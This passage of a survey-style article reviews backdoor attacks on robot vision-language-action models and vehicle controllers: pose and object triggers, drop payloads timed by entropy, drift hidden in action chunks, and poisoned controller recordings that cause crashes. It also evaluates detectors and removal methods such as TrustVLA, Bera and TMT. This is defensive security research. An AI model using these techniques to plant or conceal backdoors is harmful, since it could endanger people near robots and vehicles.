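This is possible because many VLAs receive the robot's state along with an image and a sentence. SmolVLA takes the arm's six joint values, and the π0 models in Huang and colleagues' tests take eight numbers that describe the robot's state. The attacker poisons the training data so that a particular combination of these numbers is paired with malicious actions. Anyone who can choose the arm's position can then trigger the backdoor. The original OpenVLA receives no joint values, so an attacker would have to rely on how the arm looks to the camera.

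A pose also avoids the main difficulty with physical objects, because a joint at 100 degrees gives nearly the same reading in any kitchen.

The attacker still has to choose the pose carefully. Suppose the elbow of a robot arm normally starts between 85 and 95 degrees. A trigger at 94 degrees would often activate by accident. At 140 degrees, the pose would look odd, and even a robot without a backdoor might fail from there. An angle of 100 degrees never occurs in the clean data, but hardly anyone would notice the difference.

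### A drop at the right moment

The payload can also be hard to notice. When DropVLA, the later name of TabVLA, makes an arm let go of an object, it looks like an ordinary slip. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an arm drops 3 objects in every 100 tasks without any attack, and that the trigger is present in 2 of every 100 tasks. The owner would count about 5 drops per 100 tasks instead of 3, and would need a long record to detect the change.

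Such an attack depends on timing, because the gripper has to be holding something. Kalra and colleagues measured the effect of timing in their racing game, where the attacker could show the trigger in only 100 frames. Showing the red square in random frames lowered the average score from 833 to 795. When the attacker instead waited for frames in which the model was almost certain of some action other than accelerating, such as steering left in a sharp bend, the score fell to −4,732, with a standard error of 1,179. The noise square lowered the score from 858 to 842 in random frames and to 577 in chosen ones.

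To find those moments, the attacker calculates the entropy of the model's action probabilities,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

which is close to zero when one action has nearly all the probability. In their discussion, Kalra and colleagues describe the chosen moments as states of high uncertainty, which is the reverse of the rule they tested.

This attacker needs to read the model's probabilities and insert the square into the model's camera images while the model is running. Someone who leaves a cube on a table has no such control, and the cube is usually in view from the start, so the model itself must have learnt to wait.

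### Small errors in a block of actions

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the payload over many small deviations. It exploits action chunking, in which a model outputs several actions from one camera image and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model receives another image. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, predicts eight actions at a time, so a robot carrying out all eight at 20 actions a second would move for 0.4 seconds without correction.

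Chunking makes robots faster and smoother, but it also lets errors add up. Each action in OpenVLA's format is a change in position, so if every action in a block is slightly wrong in the same direction, the gripper moves further off course with each one.

In an invented example, a backdoored model shifts every action 1 mm to the left, and each new camera image lets it correct half of the accumulated offset. If the model gets a new image after every action, the offset grows from 1 mm to 1.5 mm, then 1.75 mm, and levels off at 2 mm. If it gets one only after every ten actions, the offsets are ten times larger and level off at 20 mm. When an arm picks up a cup, a 2 mm offset would rarely matter, but a 20 mm offset could make the gripper miss the rim.

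A safety check that stops any single action more than, say, 5 mm off course would let every action through, because none is off by more than 1 mm. Detecting the deviation would require comparing the whole path with the intended one.

If a model outputs positions instead of changes in position, as Bühler and Schutera's SmolVLA did for its joints, a constant shift of 1 mm stays at 1 mm. To make the arm drift, the attacker has to train a shift that grows over the block. BadVLA's arm also drifted off course, but a deliberate drift gives the attacker some control over the direction.

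### A controller that amplifies a rhythm

A low-level controller sits below the planner or driving model and turns a target such as "stay 15 metres behind the car in front" into acceleration and braking. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues describe what they consider the first backdoor attack on these controllers.

Such a controller isn't a neural network and has only a few adjustable numbers. A PID controller, a very common kind, calculates its command u from the error e, the difference between the measured and the desired value:

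u = K_p · e + K_i · (sum of e over time) + K_d · (rate of change of e).

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies several errors, such as those in distance and relative speed, by a matrix K. Engineers can calculate K or the three PID numbers from recorded drives, so an attacker who alters the recordings changes the controller. This attack would not work on controllers tuned by hand.

Three numbers can't store a rule about a red mug. The attack relies on the fact that any controlled vehicle amplifies some rhythms more than others. The highest amplification at any frequency ω is

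‖G‖∞ = max over ω of σ_max(G(e^{jω})),

where σ_max is the largest factor by which the system magnifies an oscillation at that frequency. The attacker searches for changes to the recordings that make this peak as high as possible. Each data point may change only slightly, only a chosen share of the points may change, and the resulting controller must remain stable, because engineers would discard an unstable one at once.

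To trigger the backdoor in adaptive cruise control, the attacker drives ahead of the victim and repeatedly speeds up and slows down at the peak frequency. A third car with ordinary cruise control drives between them and copies these speed changes. The backdoored car responds too late and too strongly, and hits the third car, while the attacker drives on undamaged. In one simulated run at 72 km/h, the attacker's speed varied at 0.55 radians a second, a cycle of about 11 seconds. The victim was still braking after the car ahead had begun to accelerate, then sped up to 100 km/h as that car slowed down again.

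For lane keeping, the trigger is a row of evenly spaced patches on the road, which make the measured centre of the lane swing from side to side. The table gives the simulator results in per cent.

| Controller | Crashes, attacker accelerates at up to 3 m/s² | Crashes, 3.5 to 5 m/s² | Lane keeping, share of the car's width over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 33.3 | 100 | 62.0 |
| LQR | 77.8 | 100 | 43.0 |

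All the corresponding scores without a backdoor were zero. For lane keeping, this was by design, since Burbano and colleagues set the trigger's strength so that an untampered car just touched the line. The comparison is still fair because both cars faced the same trigger. For a car 2.09 m wide, 62% of the width is about 1.3 m.

The attack also worked on small robot cars travelling at 1 m/s. The victim crashed in half of the trials when the attacker varied its own speed by 0.25 m/s, and in all of them when it varied its speed by 0.5 m/s or more. A car with an untampered controller never crashed. In the simulator, adding moderate random noise to the attacker's driving didn't reduce the number of crashes, so the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the rhythm exactly.

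To test whether the backdoor could be found, the team ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, 30 times on each controller. It found one crash with PID and none with LQR. Acero always picks the action that brings the cars closer together at the next moment, but in this attack the gap has to widen first. The test therefore shows a weakness in one search method. An engineer who plotted amplification against frequency, a standard check in control engineering, would see the peak.

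The trigger is also less secret than a learnt one. The controller responds to a rhythm from any source, so a driver ahead who happened to speed up and slow down about every 11 seconds could start the same swings. A car that keeps accelerating at 5 m/s², enough to go from 0 to 100 km/h in under six seconds, would also be easy to notice on a motorway.

The changes to the data are extremely small. In one lane-keeping test, Burbano and colleagues changed 10% of the data points, each by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the data, and the peak amplification rose from 1 to 2.5. When they made the changes less than half as large, they had to alter more of the data to get a similar effect. The attacks on VLAs need a smaller share of altered data, but each altered recording is far more conspicuous.

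### Two defences for poisoned controllers

Burbano and colleagues tested two defences, both applied while engineers calculate the controller's numbers. The simpler one, regularisation, penalises large values. The table gives the backdoored controllers' peak amplification factors, with the most effective penalty strength for each.

| Controller | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
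| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

For PID, the penalty acts directly on the three numbers. A very strong penalty pushes them towards zero, which removes the backdoor but also leaves a controller that does nothing, and the table doesn't show how much normal driving suffered. For LQR, the penalty acts on an intermediate quantity in the calculation. As it gets stronger, the result approaches the controller that a standard method would derive from the same poisoned data, which can still have a sharp peak. This is why the penalty didn't help with the most dangerous of the four.

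The other defence, robust optimisation, is for LQR. It assumes that the true recordings lie within a set distance of the collected ones, and looks for the best controller whose peak amplification stays below a limit γ for every dataset within that distance. There are infinitely many such datasets, so Burbano and colleagues use the matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, to replace the separate conditions for each dataset with a single one that ordinary software can solve. In the cruise-control test, the protected controller had no high peak, and its response stayed close to that of an untampered controller.

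Unlike the penalty, this comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only if no data point has changed by more than ε, which the defender has to guess without knowing how large the attacker's changes are. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, while a guess that is too high makes the controller allow for larger changes than the attacker made, which would probably make it more cautious than necessary.

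## Retraining, detection and removal

Burbano and colleagues' two defences apply while engineers are calculating a controller from recordings, so they suit a company that trains its own controllers. Most buyers receive a finished robot or model, and the checks they can run depend on which part the attacker changed. In two of the four attack families, the attacker tampers only with parts outside the models.

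### Backdoors that a defender can delete

The contextual backdoor does not change the planner's weights, so a user who replaces the poisoned demonstrations with their own should get a normal planner without retraining. This works only if the user can see and edit the prompt, which an online service may not allow.

Code review did badly against this attack because the developers in Liu and colleagues' test couldn't open the function that checks for the trigger object. Reading more programs would help only a little. If 7% of programs for instructions without the trigger word contain a stray call, a reviewer who reads 20 such programs has a 77% chance of coming across at least one, but could easily dismiss a stray call to a harmless-sounding function.

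TrojanRobot can also be undone by deleting the extra model, which restores the original pipeline. Comparing the object lists that enter and leave that model exposes it, but the lists differ only when the model reacts to something in view, so a short log may contain no difference. A detector that monitors the internal features of the robot's own models wouldn't help, because those models are working normally.

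Planners with backdoored weights, like those in BALD and BEAT, write out their reasoning, which a person or a program can search for invented rules. VLAs don't produce such text. Someone who holds the training recordings can compare each one with its instruction, which would expose GoBA's poison but not clean-label poison. A user who has downloaded only the weights can retrain the model, clean up the camera images or monitor the robot while it works.

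### Compression and noise

The easiest measure is to degrade the camera image slightly to try to destroy the trigger while keeping the scene usable. *BadVLA* tested this with the pixel block as the trigger. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.8% on untouched images, 97.7% with the strongest image compression and 94.1% with the strongest added noise.

Even that small decline isn't evidence of protection, because BadVLA's ASR also falls when the robot gets worse at its ordinary tasks, and this accounts for the whole change. With the strongest noise on LIBERO-Object, for example, clean success was 86.7%, against 98.3% for an untampered model on normal images. Dividing the first by the second gives 88.2%, exactly the reported ASR, so every triggered run still failed.

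Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *TrustVLA*, with 500 triggered runs in each LIBERO suite. The backdoored robot completed none of these runs with either measure at the same strength. This is unsurprising for a trigger that covers a visible part of the image, since compression strong enough to hide a mug would also hide the cup the robot is supposed to pick up.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

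Users usually fine-tune a downloaded model for their own robot. Two papers report very different results on whether this removes backdoors.

*BadVLA* backdoored a model trained on one LIBERO suite and then fine-tuned it on the others. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't do the new tasks at all. Afterwards it completed 70% to 100% of them without the trigger, and the average ASR was between 90.6% and 97.9%, depending on the starting suite. These averages include the original suite, whose scores carried over unchanged. For the three new suites alone, they range from 87.5% to 97.7%. The lowest single ASR, 71.2%, again reflects weak clean performance. As far as one can tell from the formula, the trigger worked as reliably as before.

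In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are not the Zhou teams behind BadVLA and GoBA, found that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakens BadVLA. They also presented INFUSE, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacker tampers with a general model before releasing it and has no access to the user's data or training. The table gives the results in per cent after fine-tuning on clean data, with ASR calculated using BadVLA's formula.

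| Model and test | Success of an untampered model | ASR, BadVLA | ASR, INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4 | 31.7 | 95.3 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8 | 45.2 | 85.9 |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7 | 39.4 | 91.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3 | 36.6 | 79.8 |

Two older kinds of attack did worse than BadVLA against OpenVLA. A simple poisoning attack modelled on *BadNets* had an ASR of 7.8%, and one that pushes the model towards the most distant action reached 27.4%.

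The conflict over BadVLA probably comes from who controlled the second round of training. BadVLA's training recipe freezes the perception module, which holds the backdoor, while the rest of the network learns its tasks. The paper doesn't say which parts the later fine-tuning updated. If the researchers kept the perception module frozen, they protected the backdoor from the fine-tuning meant to test it. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticise BadVLA for assuming that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. In their tests, the user trains without the attacker's involvement.

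The starting models also differed. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoors in a model trained on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other tasks, whereas *BadVLA* started from a model specialised in a single suite. They also had to reimplement another group's attack, and their version may have been weaker than the original, although they report that its ASR was high before fine-tuning and fell sharply afterwards. Repeating the original *BadVLA* test with no modules frozen would show how much the freezing matters.

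Even in the less alarming result, fine-tuning didn't reliably remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the OpenVLA model with BadVLA's backdoor completed 54% to 68% of triggered tasks, while an untampered model completed 93% to 97%. On π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal, BadVLA's attack success rate was still 72.5%. Years earlier, retraining Gu and colleagues' sign detector on Swedish signs had also weakened its backdoor without removing it.

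There is good evidence from simulation that INFUSE survives fine-tuning. When Fu and colleagues reproduced the attack with a round of clean fine-tuning, the robot failed all 2,000 runs with the trigger and still completed at least 92.6% of runs without it in every suite. The evidence from the real arm is weaker because the arm performed its tasks poorly even without the trigger. When the task was to put an object in a box, its success rate fell from 18% without the trigger to 2% with it, which gives an ASR of 88.9%.

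Another option is weight auditing, which resets the share of modules whose weights have changed most suspiciously. Both teams tested it on INFUSE with a share of 20% and got different results. Zhou and colleagues report an ASR of 90.4% afterwards, while Fu and colleagues report an average of 60.1%, with individual suites ranging from 20.9% to 98.9%. Such varied results make the defence hard to rely on, and it had almost no effect on BadVLA, leaving an ASR of 99.9%.

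### Removal methods from other vision systems

Researchers have developed many ways to clean triggers out of images for classifiers and image encoders. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried five of them on real robots, along with SparseVLM, which discards less useful parts of an image to save computation. None of the six was designed to remove a backdoor from a complete vision-language model, so defences designed for that purpose remain largely untested on robots.

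The researchers trained backdoors into two robot models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, by poisoning 30% of the training data. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, and the payload was a dangerous movement such as hitting the table. An attack counts as successful only if the robot makes that movement. The results table gives percentages for OpenVLA, averaged over four tasks with 30 trials each. Bera is the researchers' own method.

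| Defence | How it treats the image or model | ASR | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| ZIP | Blurs the image, then redraws it | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| UNICORN | Tries to reconstruct the trigger | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| BTI-DBF(P) | Reconstructs the trigger, then fine-tunes | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| SampDetox | Adds noise, then removes it | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| SparseVLM | Drops some image tokens | 75.0 | 76.7 |
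| DeDe | Hides random parts and redraws them | 49.2 | 76.7 |
| Bera | Hides suspicious parts and redraws them | 5.0 | 80.0 |

The older methods alter the whole image or a random part of it, which removes detail the robot needs for grasping and often leaves the trigger visible. Bera first looks for the trigger by comparing the features of each image patch with those from about a fifth of the robot's successful clean runs, and marks patches that lie unusually far from the normal range. It keeps only the marked patches that also attract unusual attention in the network's deeper layers. A small decoder trained on the robot's own images then fills in these patches from their surroundings.

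A defence can prevent the dangerous movement without restoring the robot's ability to do its job. For example, the robot may no longer hit the table but still fail to pick up the can. On DexGraspVLA, the robot completed the user's task in 74.2% of triggered trials with Bera, 34.2% with DeDe (the next best defence) and 8.3% with UNICORN.

The checkerboard trigger was an easier target for Bera than many attacks in this field would be, because a checkerboard looks out of place in almost any scene. When Li and colleagues used a red bottle cap, which fits in among ordinary objects, the attack success rate was higher and the defence was somewhat less reliable.

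### Finding the trigger and painting it out

Fu and colleagues developed the same idea further in TrustVLA, which checks whether anything is wrong before it alters an image. TrustVLA shares three authors with Bera, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

TrustVLA needs access to the model's internal features and a small set of clean runs. At every layer, it converts the features of each image patch into an uncertainty score,

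EU = V / (E + 2V),

where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and E is the total evidence that the patch provides for the various tokens. Normally some patches give much more evidence than others. A trigger can raise E across the whole image, which flattens the differences. Suppose one patch has E = 2V and another has E = 6V, so that their scores are 0.25 and 0.125. If the trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the scores become 0.045 and 0.016, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.125 to 0.029.

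TrustVLA combines several measures of this kind into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the range seen in clean runs. To find the cause, it picks out small image regions that gain importance in the later layers, covers each in turn and recalculates the score. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA paints over that region and passes the repaired image to the robot. If no region does this, the robot can stop.

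On OpenVLA, the detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 runs triggered by BadVLA and all 2,000 triggered by INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack. After repair, the remaining ASR, which Fu and colleagues define as the share of ordinary success that the trigger still destroys, averaged 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. The repair was less effective on π0.5, where the remaining ASR reached as much as 24.1%.

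TrustVLA was also tested on a real arm running a backdoored π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 runs per condition. When the task was to stack blocks, the trigger cut successes from 28 to 1, and TrustVLA brought them back to 24. When the task was to put strawberries in a bowl, the trigger cut successes from 17 to 1, and TrustVLA brought them back to 15. An untampered model succeeded 26 times on the strawberry task, so the backdoor had noticeably reduced performance even without the trigger. It also reduced performance in simulation, where the backdoored π0.5 completed 79.8% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger, against 88.4% for an untampered model.

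The detector needs enough clean data to avoid false alarms. In a separate test on stored features, calibrating with five clean samples produced false alarms in 17.2% of cases, and using 40 samples reduced this to 2.5%. Fu and colleagues also trained BadVLA backdoors to look normal to the detector. The detector still caught all 100 triggered runs, but this was a small test of one way to evade it, and they do not claim that it is robust against attackers who adapt.

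### TMT on unfamiliar tasks

A robot's owner will eventually give it a new task, so a detector has to distinguish new behaviour from malicious behaviour. It also has to recognise attacks like GoBA, in which the arm moves competently but performs the wrong task. *TMT* presents a detector for these two problems. The name stands for token manifold and transition, the two signals the detector monitors.

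1. The defender records trigger-free runs of the possibly backdoored robot. The main test used three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. The robot's own weights stay frozen throughout.
2. One small network learns what the tokens entering the language model normally look like, given the tokens from the previous step.
3. Another learns how the features normally change from one layer to the next.
4. The defender sets an alarm threshold for each signal, using clean runs held back for the purpose.
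5. While the robot works, TMT scores every step and raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold.

The first network uses flow matching, as π0 does for movements, but runs the path from the real tokens X to random noise ε. It learns to predict the velocity ε − X. At the very start of the path it sees only X, and because the noise averages zero, its best prediction is −X. The anomaly score is therefore

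s = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (N · d),

where f is the network's prediction, c is the average of the previous step's tokens, N is the number of tokens and d is the number of values in each. For a familiar token with a single value of 3, a good network predicts −3 and the score is 0. If an unfamiliar token has a value of 7 and the network predicts −4, the score is 9.

The second signal is the error in predicting

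Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ,

the change in the features H between layer ℓ and the next, scaled by its usual size σ_ℓ. TMT monitors only one pair of layers for this signal, and it needs an incident to choose the pair. During further runs on familiar tasks, the token signal has to flag a suspicious run. If the layer errors in that run are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair with the largest excess and keeps it from then on.

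The table gives the percentage of triggered runs detected, followed by the percentage of clean runs with at least one false alarm. The model is OpenVLA-OFT. The last column gives the average number of model queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm on new tasks.

| Attack | TMT, new tasks | TMT, all tasks familiar | TrustVLA, new tasks | TMT's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 100 / 1.6 | 100 / 0.6 | 0 |
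| GoBA | 83.4 / 8.6 | 95.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.3 |
| DropVLA | 73.6 / 0 | 100 / 1.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 5.7 |

TrustVLA's poor scores against GoBA and DropVLA suggest that its success against BadVLA and INFUSE doesn't extend to attacks that leave most of the robot's behaviour intact. Unfamiliar tasks only partly explain these scores, because TrustVLA detected just 18.6% of GoBA's runs and 10.0% of DropVLA's even when the defender had clean runs of every task. However, the comparison comes from a rival team, which had to adapt TrustVLA to its own set-up.

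Detectors adapted from image and language models did no better on new tasks. The best of the four caught 5.7% of GoBA's runs and 6.0% of DropVLA's. Programs that predict robot failures did well against BadVLA in one case, but GoBA's arm doesn't fail in any way they would detect. *TMT* calls its comparison post hoc, so the choices behind it may favour the new method somewhat.

TMT's most serious limitation is that it needs an earlier incident. On new tasks, the token signal alone detected 0.6% of GoBA's runs, and the layer signal accounted for almost all detections. The layer signal starts only after someone has triggered the backdoor on a familiar task and TMT has detected it. A robot that first encountered the toxic box during a new job would have very little protection. The defender also has to be sure that the trigger was absent from the clean runs, which is difficult if the trigger might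 be an object that is always in the room, such as a potted plant.

If GoBA's trigger appeared in one job out of 1,000, TMT's 8.6% false-alarm rate on new tasks would produce about 86 false alarms for each job with the trigger. TMT also misses some triggers, so an operator would see about 100 false alarms for each correct one and would soon start to ignore the alarms.

The detection delay matters most for DropVLA. If the arm carries out eight actions per query at 20 actions a second, a delay of 5.7 queries lasts about 2.3 seconds. The alarm would often come after the object had hit the floor, though it could still prevent the next drop.

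*TMT* also reports a test on a real arm running π0.5, in which an eggplant triggered GoBA and the arm moved a knife instead of a carrot. After being fitted on two tasks, TMT caught every triggered run on two others with no false alarms. The reported figures are consistent with 60 clean runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. Random network distillation, a much simpler method that monitored only the robot's state, also scored perfectly, so the test was evidently too easy to show any benefit from TMT's added complexity.

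*TMT* didn't cover backdoors that respond to their trigger only when other conditions are also met. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) found that detection can fall sharply against these conditional backdoors, from 96–98% to 1–18% for one detector.

### Training the backdoor out

An alarm prompts the owner to stop the robot but doesn't remove the backdoor. *TMT* includes a preliminary removal method that doesn't need a clean version of the model. The method relies on a backdoored robot still moving correctly when the trigger is absent.

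The defender makes two copies of the backdoored model, a fixed teacher and a student to be retrained. Two simulated scenes run in parallel, identical except that one contains the trigger. The teacher receives images only from the clean scene, and its actions drive the robot in both. The student learns to produce the teacher's action from either scene's images, so it keeps its ordinary skill and learns to ignore the trigger. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO-10 tasks completed before and after retraining.

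| Attack | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 → 91.8 | 0 → 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 → 94.6 | 0.4 → 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 → 94.4 | 0 → 95.5 |

These results are much better than those from clean fine-tuning, probably because the student trains on pictures that contain the trigger. Clean data has no examples of how to act when the red mug is present. The need for such pictures also limits the method, because the defender has to know the trigger and be able to reproduce it. An alarm from TMT identifies a suspicious run but not the object that caused it, so the owner would still have to work out whether it was the mug, the plant or the upside-down cup.

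## The four families compared

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed a classification of backdoors into four families, each with a trigger form and a consequence for robots. A good classification would help defenders identify the trigger, which they must know to retrain a robot by *TMT*'s method. It would also help them find a poisoned prompt, which they can delete without knowing the trigger.

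| Family | Trigger form | Consequence for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | A latent feature | Precise, stealthy control over the robot's decisions |
| Physical | Real-world objects | "Model-agnostic" activation in physical deployment |
| Contextual | In-context demonstrations | No change to the weights |
| Pipeline | The interface between planner and controller | Survives the move from simulation to reality, and the reuse of modules |

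Only one of the four entries in the middle column, real-world objects, would set off a backdoor, so the column is a poor guide to what to put in front of a robot during a test. Poisoned demonstrations carry the contextual backdoor into the planner, but a word and an object activate it. TrojanRobot's extra model sits at the interface, and a CD or a blue block activates it. BadVLA's triggers were a pixel block, a mug and a stick, and the latent feature is how the altered model represents them.

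The next table sets out what the experiments in each family show.

| Family | What the attacker alters | Where the backdoor resides | Access needed | Trigger | Payload | Strongest physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Example prompts, plus a function on the robot | Prompt and function | Control of the prompt and a way to install code | A word and an object together | Anything the function can do | A test vehicle hit a box in 8 of 10 runs with the trigger picture and in 0 of 10 without it |
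| Pipeline | The connection between two modules | An added model | Ability to assemble or rewire the robot's software | An object | The arm moves the wrong object, or nothing | A real arm did the attacker's task in 83% of trials with one vision model, and in 44% on average over four |
| Optimised | The training objective, sometimes also the trigger's design | The robot model's weights | Control of the training | A patch or an object | Usually failure, in a few attacks a chosen task | A real arm did the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs |
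| Physical | A few training recordings | The robot model's weights | Ability to contribute data | An everyday object, sometimes with a word | Anything from an open gripper to a whole task | A real arm did the attacker's task in 50% of trials, with a cube and a trigger word |

The contextual backdoor has the clearest physical result, in which it drove a full-size vehicle into an obstacle. In their overview of attacks, Ma and colleagues rate optimised and physical backdoors as high risk, meaning a safety-critical hazard, and contextual and pipeline backdoors as medium, meaning unstable or degraded behaviour. The contextual backdoor surely belongs in the higher class. A lower rating would make sense if it took into account that the attack needs an installed function, but the key defines the ratings by consequence alone.

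### Labels that answer different questions

The evidence in the optimised row comes from *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, but it could equally have gone in the physical row, because the trigger on the real arm was a blue cup. The families overlap because they are named for different aspects of an attack. "Optimised" describes how the attacker implants the backdoor, "physical" describes what triggers it, and "contextual" and "pipeline" describe roughly where it is.

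TrojanRobot is a pipeline attack with a physical trigger, and BadVLA is an optimised attack that also works with a mug as the trigger. The contextual backdoor arguably belongs to all four families. Its attacker optimises the demonstrations by setting language models against each other, an object triggers the payload, the demonstrations are in the prompt, and the harmful code is in an added function. Ma and colleagues describe BALD before they introduce the families and don't assign it to one.

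ATAAT is also hard to place in one family. Chen and colleagues claim it is the first "implicit decoupled" attack through data poisoning. "Decoupled" means that the attack keeps clean and triggered learning apart, an idea from BadVLA, and "implicit" means that the attacker achieves this by altering data, without touching the training. ATAAT belongs with BadVLA by method but with GoBA by the access it needs. A company deciding whose recordings to accept would want to find it grouped with GoBA.

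*AttackVLA*, by Li and colleagues, classifies the same attacks differently. It lists four kinds of backdoor (data poisoning, weight poisoning, manipulation of hidden states, and attacks on a model's written reasoning) and puts every earlier VLA backdoor, including BadVLA, under data poisoning. BadVLA does train on images with an added trigger, but it uses no false demonstrations and depends on an objective that only the trainer can set. A company that relied on this list and vetted its recordings carefully would still be vulnerable to BadVLA if it outsourced the training.

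### Do physical triggers work on any model?

The "model-agnostic" label is based on GoBA. The term suits adversarial patches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes a patch attack called EDPA that disrupts features that many robot models share, so the attacker doesn't need to design it for one architecture. GoBA's toxic-substance box doesn't disrupt those features by itself, so it should not affect a model that never trained on the poisoned recordings, just as the mug did not affect BadVLA's untampered models.

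GoBA shows that one set of poisoned recordings can backdoor two quite different models. OpenVLA and π0 both nearly always reached for the box, but π0 completed the attacker's task much more often.

*AttackVLA* reports results that depend much more on the model when the trigger is an object without a trigger word. With a popcorn container as the only trigger, BackdoorVLA's targeted success on LIBERO-Goal was 47.7% on SpatialVLA, 5.3% on OpenVLA and 2.2% on π0-fast. On LIBERO-Object, it was 98.9% on OpenVLA, 75.6% on π0-fast and 64.4% on SpatialVLA. The choice of object made much less difference, with a cup and a wine bottle each reaching 100% on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Object.

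All these tests were simulations, so they don't support the words "in physical deployment" either. The closest evidence comes from the later *TMT* test, in which an eggplant triggered GoBA on one real arm. Ma and colleagues also write that GoBA can make a robot attack a user, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments the arm only moved household objects and the box.

### Do pipeline attacks survive the move to reality?

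TrojanRobot's physical tests involved no transfer from digital training to physical deployment, so they do not prove that a backdoor can survive one, although Ma and colleagues say they do. Wang and colleagues trained the weaker version of TrojanRobot's module on photographs of real scenes, and the stronger version needed no training. Their simulator tests used other robot systems, which had no vision module to mislead.

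The prompted attacks worked on the real arm, but much less often than in the simulators.

The evidence that attacks can be reused across modules is somewhat stronger, because the same added model worked when placed in front of several vision models. Its success still depended heavily on which vision model the robot used.

### How other surveys sort the attacks

Huang and colleagues' survey of robots that run on language models avoids much of the overlap by sorting backdoors only by how they get in. They put the contextual backdoor under in-context learning, TrojanRobot under the supply chain and BALD under training-time Trojans. The boundary between the last two categories is blurred, because BALD's attacker publishes a poisoned model for others to download, and the survey lists compromised model files among supply-chain attacks. Huang and colleagues consider the in-context route the most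 accessible because it requires little effort, but it does so only if the attacker's function is already on the robot. Their survey covers planners, so it has no category for BadVLA or GoBA.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite coverage, including VLAs but not poisoned prompts or added modules. It separates training-time attacks from run-time attacks, then divides the training-time group into backdoors that work through the inputs and those that exploit timing or the robot's state. SilentDrift and *State Backdoor* fit naturally into this scheme, but not into Ma and colleagues' families. Clean-Action also fits. It adds brief pauses or tiny disturbances to recordings without changing the action labels, and although each disturbance is harmless, together they make a long task fail. The survey's summary table mixes its labels much as Ma and colleagues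 do, with types such as "physical", "state", "clean-label" and "stealthy".

*Safety in Embodied AI*, by Li and colleagues, sorts attacks by the robot's capabilities and lists backdoors under perception, planning, and action and interaction. They criticise a survey, apparently Ma and colleagues', for not breaking attacks and defences down by component. Such a breakdown works well for a modular robot, whose parts an engineer can inspect one at a time. It is less useful for a VLA. BadVLA, for example, tampers with the part that handles images, but the damage appears in the robot's movements.

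*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies vulnerabilities by whether they originate outside the system, inside it or in a combination of the two, and counts data poisoning as external. The attacker is external, but the resulting backdoor is in the model's weights. *Physical AI* separates attacks on inputs from attacks on training and runtime infrastructure, and notes that an attacker can compromise communication, services or model updates without altering any training data. TrojanRobot fits that description better than it fits most definitions of a backdoored model.

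### Separate axes

The simplest repair is to stop looking for a single label and answer each question separately.

| Attack | Gets in through | Resides in | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual backdoor | Prompt and installed code | Prompt and function | Word and object | Chosen action |
| BALD, scenario version | A published model | Planner's weights | A kind of scene | Chosen decision |
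| TrojanRobot | Rewired software | An added model | Object | Wrong object, or no movement |
| BadVLA | Control of training | VLA's weights | Patch or object | Any failure |
| ATAAT, data version | Contributed data | VLA's weights | Sticky note | Chosen action |
| GoBA | Contributed data | VLA's weights | Object | Whole task |
| *State Backdoor* | Poisoned data | VLA's weights | Robot's pose | Malicious actions |
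| BADControl | Altered recordings | Controller's settings | A rhythm | Crash |

The data version of ATAAT closely resembles GoBA, although Ma and colleagues' classification would put them in different families. When BadVLA uses a mug as its trigger, it has the same kind of trigger as GoBA and hides in the same place, but the BadVLA attacker has to run the training and can only make the task fail.

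The columns are also useful to different people. Whoever accepts datasets and software updates needs the column on how attacks get in, an auditor needs the one on where they reside, and a tester needs the trigger column to know what to put in front of the robot. An attack with two parts, like the contextual backdoor, still needs two entries in a cell, but the table shows both parts.

### One test for three kinds of VLA backdoor

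*AttackVLA* is the only broad comparison of VLA backdoors under shared conditions. Li and colleagues ran BadVLA, TabVLA and BackdoorVLA on three models and the same four LIBERO suites, with 4% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent and the definition of success for each attack.

| Attack and trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
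|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, pixel patch | The user's task fails | 100 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
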